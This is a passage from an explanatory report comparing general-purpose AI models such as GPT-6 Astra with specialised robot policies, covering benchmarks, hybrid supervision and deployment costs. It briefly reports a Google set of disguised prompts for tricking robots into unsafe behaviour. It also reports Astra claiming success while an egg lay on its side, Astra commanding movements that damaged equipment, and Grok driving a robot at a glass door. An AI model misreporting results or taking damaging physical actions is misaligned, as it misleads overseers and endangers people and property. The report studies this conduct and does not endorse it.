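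The 9% is as important as the 66%. It suggests that more robot data alone does little for a VLA that takes written instructions, at least on tasks unlike any it has seen. If that holds for other companies' models, it weakens the simplest version of the argument from language models, that scale alone brings generality. The form of the instruction also matters.

A separate doubt is whether the tasks are really new to the model. Skild AI quotes Jim Fan of Nvidia, who notes that with enough data many behaviours need no fine-tuning, so any test of in-context learning depends on how far the task is from the training data. Generalist tried to check this for one result. It had briefly trained GEN-1.5 to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush. The model swept with a banana when given one instead, and when given a dustpan it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched nearly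 1.9 million training scenes and found nothing very similar.

Generalist calls this kind of behaviour "physical commonsense". As the company uses it, the phrase means a sense of what to do with objects that comes from handling them or from recordings of people doing so. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* (April 2026) applied it to moments in an earlier model's behaviour. The August post applied it to a model that had practised only placing one block in one bowl and then, unasked, sorted several blocks by colour. Skild AI reports similar behaviour from S1, which used a cup of water when the video showed a watering can but only the cup was available.

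Some of these examples are less distinctive than they look, since a language model could surely work out from text alone that a cup can be used to water a plant. The dustpan example supports the companies' case better, because the robot also had to find a new way to make contact with the block and carry it out while the block moved.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable VLA. Its predecessor, from July, was uneven, succeeding in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. In laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, the new model raised success rates by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task,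 and worked 20% to 30% faster. Its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, as 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports.

The factory result came from a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers, succeeding 96% of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

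Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. The number of attempts affects how precise the 96% figure is. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%. The speed affects how often a worker would have to correct mistakes. If the 96% refers to single brackets and the robot moves one every 30 seconds, that would be about five times an hour.

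The trial also tested adaptation more than breadth. 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) reports Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is short for a factory robot, and the small drop is encouraging because robots often do much worse outside the laboratory. But the job was one kind of sorting with one family of parts. The result supports the claim that a robot foundation model makes specialised policies quicker to produce, but it gives little evidence about whether the same network could do a different job at another site.

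### Robot companies after Astra

π0.7, GEN-1.5 and S1 all came out before OpenAI released Astra in September, so their makers did not design them as answers to it. Since then the robot companies' case has rested mainly on contact and speed. The article on RoboCurve's test sorts the work accordingly: Astra is strong at understanding a scene and planning a movement, while force control and rapid feedback still call for a body's own experience.

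Experience in customers' workplaces could widen that advantage. Skild AI plans to train its models on what its robots experience at work. A partner that automates the packing of online orders told Physical Intelligence in February 2026 that each model from π0 to π0.6 had clearly improved speed and reliability. Robots running these models therefore already get better with each release, much as Isola expects of robots that run on language models.

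Physical Intelligence has also begun to sell its models the way language-model companies do. On October 13 it opened a test version of a cloud service that lets customers upload data, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots. The service reduces the distribution advantage that Isola attributes to general-purpose models. It also shows that the company doesn't yet expect its models to do every customer's job without fine-tuning.

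### Is a VLA already halfway to absorption?

Someone who expects general models to absorb robot control can accept nearly all of this evidence and interpret it differently. A VLA is a language model with further training. For RT-2, that training consisted of 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Williams. If most of a VLA's breadth comes from the language model, a much better general model might need only a little robot data, or none.

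π0.7 offers some support. Its makers think that what it knows about air fryers probably came from web data as well as robot recordings. Pictures from the image generator, which had also learned from web data, made it better at unusual requests such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate.

Further support comes from *RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a family of robot models that Alibaba built on its general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. A RynnBrain model fine-tuned for action consistently beat versions of π0.5 at difficult grasping tasks. Before that fine-tuning, it had learned from nearly 20 million examples. Only 160,000 of them concerned planning how to handle objects, and most of the rest taught it to describe scenes, locate things and reason about space.

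Dang and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that a general model needs this physical grounding before it can serve as a robot's brain. But general-purpose models have also been acquiring spatial reasoning without help from roboticists. Williams writes that people first thought of connecting Astra to robots because it had become so good at 3D modelling.

The reply is weaker against Generalist, which does not start from a general-purpose backbone. It is also weaker for the action expert, which in π0.7 makes up under a fifth of the network but learns only from recorded motion. Nobody has shown that a larger language model would make this component better at fitting a puzzle piece. A direct test would keep the robot data fixed, replace the backbone with a much stronger general model, and measure whether success improves on tasks that depend on contact as well as those that depend on understanding.

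General-purpose models may take over the planning half sooner. With Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google published a set of prompts meant to trick robots into unsafe behaviour by disguising the request. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, while Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner Google built for robots, resisted 82%. This test measures safety, and the results may be different for planning a task. Still, Google would have less reason to keep making a separate planner if its main model were better at the rest of the job too.

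Under the product rule, π0.7 still counts as a robot model however much it relies on Gemma, but that reliance is a commercial weakness for Physical Intelligence. Google could build its next VLA on a Gemini model stronger than the Gemma models it gives away, and OpenAI, an investor in Physical Intelligence, now does its robotics research inside its main research group.

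## The case that general and specialised models will keep dividing the work

If Google's main Gemini model took over the planning at Mercedes-Benz, something would still have to move the robot's arms. Several robotics founders expect this division between planning and movement to last. About a week after OpenAI released Astra, Han Zheng, who runs a Chinese robotics startup, predicted a clearer split between planning models and motor skills (母, 2026, *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*). Some companies are already building hybrid systems. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research institute Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), reports that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models and that Elon Musk has described Grok as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's Optimus humanoids.

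There is also a commercial argument, which would hold even if general-purpose models learned to do everything. Most autonomous robots that earn money do one simple job quickly, cheaply and reliably, and their owners may never have a reason to replace them. This argument rests on what customers already pay for, whereas the experiments on combined systems are mainly relevant to the founders' prediction.

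### Astra as a supervisor

In September 2026, the Chinese robot company Galbot ran an unusually broad test of hybrid control in simulation. Its paper, *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), compared three set-ups: the trained policy π0.5 alone, GPT-6 Astra alone, and Astra supervising π0.5.

In the combined system, π0.5 proposes the next 50 steps of motion. Astra looks at the camera images and either lets the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 of those steps or replaces them with a correction, a gripper target that takes 1 to 5 steps. Then it looks again. When Astra works alone, it sets every target.

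The table gives success rates for the RoboDojo and RoboLab tests. For single tasks and for the robotic hands, it gives a score out of 100 that includes partial credit.

| Simulated test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra supervising π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks (success) | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboDojo, folding clothes (score) | 29 | 40 | 100 |
| RoboDojo, building a tower (score) | 38 | 12 | 64 |
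| RoboDojo, classifying objects (score) | 25 | 100 | 71 |
| RoboLab, ten one-armed tasks (success) | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Robotic hands, ten tasks (score) | 44.2 | 16.6 | 61.6 |
| Robotic hands, hanging a mug (score) | 62 | 4 | 82 |

On RoboDojo, the combination succeeded in 24 of 50 attempts and Astra alone in 13, from identical starting positions. That gap is probably too large to be luck, though each single-task score is based on only five attempts. The figures for π0.5 are less directly comparable because they come from RoboDojo's published results, which the team reweighted to match its ten tasks. The team also chose six of those tasks from the group where π0.5 does worst, which is where a supervisor can help most.

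π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the control steps in the combined runs, and Astra generated or corrected the other 14.4%. The step count is a poor guide to how much each model contributed. Without Astra, success drops from 48% to about 16%, and without π0.5 it drops to 26%. Under the removal tests, this is divided labour.

The RoboLab result points towards absorption instead. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 with π0.5, so adding π0.5 brought no benefit, though the difference is too small to show that it did harm. These tasks mostly involve picking up an object with one arm and putting it somewhere, and π0.5 had no training on them. The Galbot Team's explanation is that Astra could already plan such movements, so poor proposals from π0.5 may only have given it something to correct.

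With robotic hands, Astra badly needed the trained policy. Closing all the fingers at once could push the object away, and a weak two-finger grip could leave it poorly supported. The trained policy in this test, π0.5, had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task and usually produced a workable grasp. Astra changed only about 12% of the steps, most often after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a failed placement. For example, it redirected the wrist towards an object that had moved, or cleared away something that blocked the view.

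The combined system still failed often. If an object fell into a position that π0.5 didn't recognise, Astra had to devise a grasp, which could also fail. In one egg-placing attempt, it reported success while the egg lay on its side. In a separate test, the combined system stacked disks in order with two robotic hands in five of ten attempts, using written advice from earlier attempts. On 15 household tasks with a mobile robot, it succeeded in 29 of 75 attempts.

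The general model also used less computing when it supervised π0.5 than when it did the whole job itself. Over fifty RoboDojo attempts, it used about 625 million tokens (the small pieces of text or image that a language model processes) with π0.5 and 1.13 billion without it.

### When supervision helps and when it hurts

Two months earlier, Berman and colleagues had found almost the opposite. They had language models supervise MolmoAct, a VLA, on the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, with 200 attempts per model. MolmoAct was already good at these tasks. Every language model did far better as a supervisor than when controlling the arm itself, where the best success rate was 5.5%. But MolmoAct did substantially worse with any of these supervisors than with none.

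Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model, was a worse supervisor than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it replaced MolmoAct's proposals too often, including some that would have worked.

Berman and colleagues then built three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 improved on MolmoAct, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant portion of its attempts. Each model had only 36 attempts, and a single success was enough to beat MolmoAct's score of zero, so the result for Mythos Preview is more informative than the others.

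A simple formula accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose the policy alone succeeds with probability p. The supervisor spoils a fraction f of the attempts that would have succeeded, and rescues a fraction g of those that would have failed. Then

success with supervision = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g,

and supervision helps only if (1 − p) × g is larger than p × f.

If a policy succeeds 95% of the time, a supervisor that rescues half of its failures would add 2.5 percentage points, and would do net harm if it spoiled more than about one in 38 attempts that would otherwise succeed. If a policy succeeds 16% of the time, as π0.5 does on the Galbot Team's RoboDojo tasks, the same supervisor would add 42 points, more than it could lose by spoiling every good attempt. Consistent with this, 虎嗅 reports that letting Astra review a VLA's proposed actions raised success from 5.83% to 25.83%, with no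 new data or retraining.

A good supervisor therefore has to judge when to leave the policy alone. Berman and colleagues measured this by counting how often each model left all seven numbers of a proposed action unchanged. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about as often on the new tasks, where MolmoAct was useless, as on the familiar ones. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 did it much less on the new tasks, so they seem to have detected that the policy was failing, though they often couldn't fix the problem.

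Astra may be better than the models from July at supervising a policy without lowering its score. In the test with robotic hands, π0.5 scored a perfect 100 at retrieving a toy, both alone and with Astra supervising. Astra's supervision didn't lower the score on any of the ten tasks, including several that π0.5 already did fairly well. However, each task had only five cases, and the Galbot Team saw supervision fail in some cases that a policy had completed by itself. The design also limited how much harm Astra could do, because control went back to π0.5 whenever Astra used up its budget. The models, policies and interfaces all differed between the two studies, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from Astra.

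A factory with a well-tuned policy would gain little from a supervisor that reviews every movement. It might do better to call the general model only after something goes wrong, which keeps f close to zero and still allows some rescues. A home robot meets unfamiliar objects and requests every day, so it would benefit from much more supervision.

### How detailed the commands should be

General-purpose models seem to control legged robots best when they give coarse commands and leave the details to a trained controller. The Galbot Team had Astra guide a simulated robot over an obstacle course by specifying its body motion in fine detail for a trained controller to follow. None of the five attempts reached the goal, although Astra became steadier and got further over time. On HumanoidBench, a set of 30 simulated humanoid tasks, Astra used pretrained whole-body controllers and beat published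 results from reinforcement-learning methods on 13 tasks.

Astra shows the same pattern with arms. *Embo-Harness* (2026) had it control a robot on 20 RoboLab tasks. Success fell by 23 percentage points, to 20%, when Astra had to give joint angles directly, and by 32 points, to about 17%, when it had to give changes in joint angles. Astra did much better when it specified a pose for the gripper to reach a little later and other software controlled the joints. *Embo-Harness* concludes that Astra's skill at manipulation doesn't come mainly from learned knowledge of robot actions.

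Coarse commands shift the difficulty to the planner. When Berman and colleagues had models steer a four-legged robot through its walking policy, Mythos Preview got the best score across eleven simulated navigation tasks, 54 out of 100. On the real robot, the models had to find a table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table's reflection in a glass door and commanded the robot to charge at the door, which the walking policy did until people stopped it.

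### HomeBody and its library of skills

Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech asked in *HomeBody* (2026) whether a humanoid needs a VLA at all. They replaced the usual chain of planner, VLA and fast body controller with Astra and a library of ready-made skills for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot can walk to a place, pick up and put down objects, open a drawer, and take something out of it.

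First the robot explores an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra chooses where it should stand and look, and the system records video, depth images, laser scans and the robot's positions. Astra then uses these records to build a simulated copy of the room. The copy and the stored images serve as its memory, because a humanoid's cameras show only a small part of a kitchen at a time.

When a request arrives, Astra picks a skill and a target, such as an object in the camera image or a point in the room. The skill moves the robot's body and returns the result, and Astra then chooses the next skill. Unlike SayCan, which scored each skill's chance of success in advance, Astra can try a skill, check the result and change its plan.

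In one demonstration, a person asked a robot for forgotten medicine and told it to throw out a spoiled carton while it was there. The medicine was out of sight, but Astra found the right drawer from its stored images. The robot opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and threw away the carton. In another demonstration, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away cartons of milk and juice. Huh and colleagues used no training data from that kitchen and trained no new policy.

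The robot was slow. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) points out that the team sped up the videos considerably, and the team's clip of the robot taking an object from a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed. The article also notes that the robot did none of the rummaging that everyday tidying involves. Two requests in one kitchen show that the design can work, but they don't establish a success rate.

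A test by the data company Toloka suggests that a list of skills isn't enough on its own. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), Astra controlled a real two-armed robot. It succeeded 25% of the time on a simple task when it chose predefined motions from text descriptions, and 90% of the time on a harder task when it steered the arms using camera images. HomeBody's skills may avoid much of this problem because Astra picks targets from what the robot sees and gets feedback after each action.

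HomeBody counts against VLAs because it removes that middle layer, which should worry a robotics company that sells only a VLA. But it still divides the work, because the skills remain separate from Astra. The team could improve a skill without changing the language model, or switch to a different model and keep the skills. *HITCH* (2026), which trains a vision-language model to operate a humanoid, notes that general models have mostly controlled humanoids in this way, through skill libraries or ready-made controllers. It also notes that humanoid models trained directly on demonstrations often handle only variations of the tasks they practised, which helps explain why Huh and colleagues wanted to do without one.

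### Where robots already earn money

Rivière and Denain's review, published in February 2026, covers robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. It excludes most industrial robots, which follow scripts or a human operator. Rivière and Denain looked for evidence of reliability, speed, cost and the ability to cope with new objects and places on 14 tasks.

| Stage | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
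| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied items; moving around underwater |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Works in part in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

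The robots that have succeeded commercially do narrow tasks. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that moves items in and out of storage, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

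Single-purpose systems are in wide use. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of trucks that haul material around remote mines with little human oversight. A mine doesn't need its trucks to do anything else. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, which are just as limited, make up a market of about $10 billion.

The review is older than Astra and π0.7, so its entries for homes and laboratories may be out of date. More recent evidence suggests that paid work has changed more slowly. In August, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that startups were only beginning to test humanoids in homes, and that experts expected wider adoption to take years. On December 5, HumanoidMegaHub, a trade site, reported that about 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, and that most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. It also reported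 that Amazon was running its own 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots. Amazon has more than a million robots, most with limited autonomy.

### Why 99% is hard to displace

The cost of getting one task done is roughly

set-up cost ÷ number of tasks + cost per attempt + (1 − success rate) × cost of a human rescue.

Suppose a single-purpose picking system costs $200,000 to set up and 2 cents per attempt, succeeds 99% of the time, and needs a 50-cent rescue each time it fails. The average cost per pick is about 4.5 cents over ten million picks and about $20 over 10,000.

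Now suppose a general-purpose model needs no set-up but costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, roughly Astra's figures when it steered Toropov's robot from camera images. Each pick then costs $5.05, so the model is cheaper for jobs of up to about 40,000 picks. If the price falls to 10 cents per attempt, the break-even point rises to 1.6 million picks. Even at 2 cents, the same price as the specialised model, the general model's extra failures would make it more expensive above about 4.4 million picks.

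The set-up and rescue costs are invented, and the formula ignores speed, which would favour the single-purpose system further. A parts-loading job at BMW allows 37 seconds per cycle, and 虎嗅 reports that Astra's delays and cost currently make it a poor fit for such work. Still, the formula shows that general models would gain ground first in small or constantly changing jobs that could never repay a custom installation. Rivière and Denain describe a similar disagreement about factories. Some people think narrow machines have already taken most of the repetitive work there, so more dexterous robots would add little. Others think cheaper, more general robots would let small firms automate.

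A robot that does one job doesn't necessarily need a specialised model, however. The review found that companies tackling the hardest tasks all fine-tune a robot foundation model. It cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a fine-tuned general policy matched or beat single-task policies on nearly every task. Dyna Robotics, which has folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, also uses its own learned model. The commercial argument therefore implies that most robots will keep doing one job each. It gives less reason to expect that each job will need a model trained from scratch, or that robot companies will keep building the models themselves.

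### Will the layers merge when the top model gets faster?

One objection is that the layers exist only because general-purpose models are still slow and clumsy. On this view, once one of them can see and move quickly enough, a second model will only add cost and errors.

Recent progress makes this plausible. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on tests by XDOF, a robot-infrastructure company, in which language models directly controlled real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time two months later. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI model had managed in this test before. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task 143 times. XDOF now expects the benchmark to become too easy soon.

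The T-shirt result is awkward for the founders who defended specialised models in September. Xu Huazhe, founder of a Chinese robotics startup, told 母 that complex physical contact was the robot companies' last stronghold. In Xu's own tests, GPT-6 could pick up chopsticks but couldn't fold clothes or stack boxes. Spreading out a shirt is easier than folding one, but it requires much of the same skill. Another founder at the same conference, Zhu Zheng, gave companies that work only on robot models or world models one to two years to meet expectations. These companies sell the models that would become unnecessary if general models took over their work, so Zhu's estimate is more telling than the optimism of those who expect robot companies to keep their place.

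The reply is that speed explains only some of the failures. On the Galbot Team's obstacle course, the simulator paused for the roughly 40 seconds Astra took over each decision, and Astra still never reached the goal. The simulator was also paused in Berman and colleagues' test, where the models never got a humanoid off the floor. A faster version of the same model would fail in the same places. General-purpose models would also have to learn to handle contact and balance, perhaps from robot data. Wang Qian, who founded another Chinese robot company, argues that a developer such as OpenAI would then need its own data collection, simulators and hardware, which would make it just another robotics company. Under the product rule, though, this would still count as absorption if the robots ran on the developer's main model.

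Besides the risk of a lost connection, cost is a reason to keep a smaller model beneath the large one. Even if a large model can produce every movement, a small network on the robot can repeat a familiar one far more cheaply. That would preserve the layers even if one company supplied all of them. Customers who bought the two models as a bundle might be unable to replace one and keep the other, so suppliers would not compete to provide each layer separately.

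A better general-purpose model improves both direct control and the combined system, so a rising score for direct control doesn't by itself show that the layers are merging. The gap between the two scores is more informative. In September, the combined system led by 22 percentage points on the ten RoboDojo tasks, while the gap on RoboLab had already disappeared. If GPT-6.2 Astra or its successors closed the RoboDojo gap as well, π0.5 would have been a temporary aid on those tasks. If the gap remained as both scores rose, robot companies would still have something to sell, even to customers who already pay for the best general-purpose model.

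## How language models compare with robot policies in tests

In July 2026, the best language model that Anthropic tested finished about one in eighteen kitchen tasks when it controlled a simulated arm directly. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra ranked above 40 robot policies on RoboDojo. Language models have improved, but few of the tests ran them and robot policies under the same conditions. The size of Astra's lead, and sometimes whether it leads at all, depends on how each group set up the comparison.

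### Before Astra

Berman and colleagues had each model control a robot arm on a fixed base in kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. The models had to find the objects by sight, without being given coordinates. After each movement they received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, much as a VLA would, and answered with the next movement of the hand. Many models never finished a task. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, at 5.5%.

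The models were making more progress than these figures show. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it, though it still rarely completed the task. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks, because Opus 4.6 made more mistakes and corrections.

Modest gains at each stage of a task can produce a large jump in completed tasks. Suppose a task has four stages. A model that gets through each stage 45% of the time completes about 4% of its attempts, while one that gets through each stage 80% of the time completes about 41%. This calculation is simplified, since a real model can retry a failed grasp, but it shows why a success rate near zero was a poor guide to how close models were to succeeding.

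### Astra against 40 robot policies

In September, Zhang and colleagues ran Astra, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash on all 42 of RoboDojo's simulated tasks. The models set gripper targets, and the researchers gave them no ready-made commands for picking up or placing objects, because those would have solved part of the task. Astra and GPT-5.5 each made 50 attempts per task, or 2,100 per model. DeepSeek-Flash made ten per task because of the cost.

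Astra succeeded 472 times, a rate of 22.48%. DM0.5, the best of the 40 policies on the public ranking, scored 19.34%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%. All three language models used the same path-planning software, so the software cannot explain Astra's result.

RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five skills and averages the five success rates. Its open-ended tasks depend on an instruction in words or pictures, such as picking out a named object. The precision tasks include inserting a key and plugging in a charger.

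| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | Best robot policy at this skill | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% (MolmoAct2) | 2.8% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% (Xiaomi-Robotics-1) | 0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% (G0.5) | 0% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% (G0.5) | 0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% (DM0.5) | 1.7% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% (DM0.5) | 0.9% |

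Astra ranks first only because of the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would lead by 23.7% to 20.4%. Such tasks belong in a benchmark for general robots, since people will ask for things the robots weren't trained to do. They matter much less to a factory whose robot does the same few jobs all year.

The gaps on single tasks are much wider than the gap in the averages. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.7% for the best policy. It completed an equation in 40% of attempts, and no policy ever did. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time, and it built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for G0.5. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a mahjong task, it picked the correct tile but never completed the task in 50 attempts, while G0.5 succeeded 90% of the time.

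Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak "physical commonsense", borrowing Generalist's term, but acknowledge that the interface may also have contributed. Astra could only specify a pose and wait for the arm to reach it, which works poorly for tasks that need continuous contact. It also had no depth measurements, and it saw camera images from only the last two turns.

Astra adapted surprisingly well when the researchers altered its camera images or movements. They tested it on eight pick-up scenes that it could already solve. It solved all eight with every image upside down, six with the images mirrored, four with the signs of all coordinates reversed, and three when each movement landed about 10 cm off target in a random direction. In one run with reversed coordinates, Astra detected from its wrist camera's view of the near edge of the table that it had confused forward and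 back, then picked up the scissors. Eight scenes are too few to rank the disturbances by difficulty, and the researchers did not test a robot policy under the same conditions.

They also started RoboDojo's tests on real robots, but stopped after Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. Of the 33 trials they kept, only one succeeded fully, at stacking bowls. Those trials are only what was left of the unfinished tests, so they don't give a reliable success rate. Still, they are a reason for caution about the simulated ranking, since a collision in simulation can at most make an attempt fail.

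### A different ranking on RoboLab

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, by researchers at Galbot, reports tests run in the same month. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts at the one-armed RoboLab tasks, compared with 18 each for π0.5 and Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, and 17 for DreamZero.

RoboLab supplies no training data for its tasks, so all three robot policies had to rely on what they had learned from DROID, a separate collection of robot recordings. On RoboDojo, π0.5 had weights fine-tuned for the benchmark's tasks. A company that installs a robot for one job will also fine-tune its policy, so its situation is closer to RoboDojo, while RoboLab is closer to the situation of a family that asks a robot for something new every day.

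Training is only part of the explanation, because Astra's success rate was 98% on the ten RoboLab tasks but 26% on the team's ten RoboDojo tasks. Most of the RoboLab tasks are simple pick-and-place, while many of the RoboDojo tasks need two arms or involve objects that bend or tip over.

Astra also led the Galbot team's navigation tests, in which a simulated robot has to follow spoken-style directions or find an object in a building. It scored 92% on following directions and 82% on finding objects, but took long detours when searching. The systems had different camera views, which weakens the comparison. Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robotic hand when turning an object already in the hand. Small networks trained by trial and error for those tasks did better.

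### Five benchmarks in October

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) tested Astra on 164 simulated tasks from five benchmarks. It covers a wider range of tasks than the September studies of robot arms.

| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | A leading robot policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Plus | One-armed tasks with altered scenes | 83.5% | 85.5% (StarVLA-π) |
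| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two-armed tasks with varied scenes | 76.0% | 66.8% (OpenWAM-α) |
| UniVTAC | Grasping and insertion with touch sensors | 72.5% | 62.9% (FTP-1) |
| RoboDojo | Two-armed tasks across five skills | 26.9% | 19.3% (DM0.5) |
| RoboCasa GR1 | Tabletop tasks with a humanoid's hands | 19.0% | 60.5% (OpenWAM-α) |

Astra was not trained for these benchmarks, but its prompt included the cameras' positions and a worked example of the task, made up of video frames, written steps and recorded movements. On UniVTAC, it also received touch readings and exact depth. The table therefore compares a general-purpose model given one example in its prompt with policies already trained on many examples of robot data.

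The two research groups disagree about whether examples help. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on five difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks, Astra succeeded 64% of the time with no example, 86% with the full set of frames, text and movements, and 46% with only the first and last frames. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration on 34 RoboDojo tasks, and its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example contained images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was plain text. They suspect that Astra may have copied positions from the example into a scene where they didn't fit. They also suggest that an example adds little when the model already understands the task but can't perform it accurately enough. This second explanation fits their results, because on the 15 tasks that Astra never solved unaided, it succeeded in only two of 150 attempts when given the example with images.

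Zhou and colleagues also grouped the 164 tasks by what they require. Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that test understanding of the instruction and 59% at those that test generalisation, but only 36% at precision tasks and 35% at tasks that involve rotating, pouring or working a hinge. This agrees with the RoboDojo profile, though the mix of benchmarks exaggerates the contrast. Almost half of the precision attempts came from RoboCasa GR1, where Astra did badly on nearly every task. Without that benchmark, its success rate was 51% on precision and 72% on generalisation. On RoboTwin 2.0, it did about as well on precision tasks as on generalisation.

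### How much better sensing helps

Astra might miss a target because it can't judge distance or because it can't coordinate a movement. A depth camera might fix the first problem, which would leave a robot company with little advantage, but better sensors won't be enough to fix the second. Zhou and colleagues ran several experiments that help distinguish these explanations.

Astra first attempted four difficult LIBERO-Plus tasks with different information about depth, making 40 attempts with each version. It succeeded in 47.5% of attempts with ordinary images, 60% when the prompt also gave the cameras' positions, and 67.5% with an exact depth map. In three examples where Astra had to estimate the depth of objects from images and camera positions, its average error was between 2 and 4 cm, which is accurate enough to find a bowl but much too coarse to insert a plug.

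Touch made a larger difference. On five UniVTAC tasks, with 100 attempts for each version, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with images alone. Adding pictures from touch sensors raised this to 30%, and replacing those pictures with the measured forces, written as numbers, raised it to 50%. While inserting an HDMI plug, Astra inferred from a rise in vertical force that something was blocking the plug, corrected the position and resumed. Many of the real arms in other tests have no such sensors, so those tests probably understate what Astra could do with a better-equipped robot.

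Even so, Astra failed half of these attempts with the most useful version of the touch data. The researchers also built a small benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, with familiar objects and simple goals that require difficult movements, such as turning a long bar to fit through a narrow opening or standing a book upright in a slot. Astra succeeded in only 4 of 36 scenes, or 18 when the prompt included an example. In one failure, it knocked over a vase while carrying a mango towards the right place. In another, the bar got stuck at the opening because Astra didn't turn it and move it forward at the same time.

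Another kind of failure looks easier to fix. On October 20, the testing platform RoboColiseum published simulated results for four language models, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions told it to use the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The model could evidently perform the movement and only needed to be told which grip to use, though 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* attributes the failure to a lack of physical common sense. The long bar is a harder problem, because Astra had correctly identified where the bar had to go.

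On RoboColiseum, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and Astra 75.99%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Astra was therefore no longer the only model that could control a robot directly. All four models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but trailed a policy named Paimon at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. Noise in the images or a partly blocked camera lowered every model's score, and Sol's fell by more than twice as much as any other model's.

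### Astra on real arms

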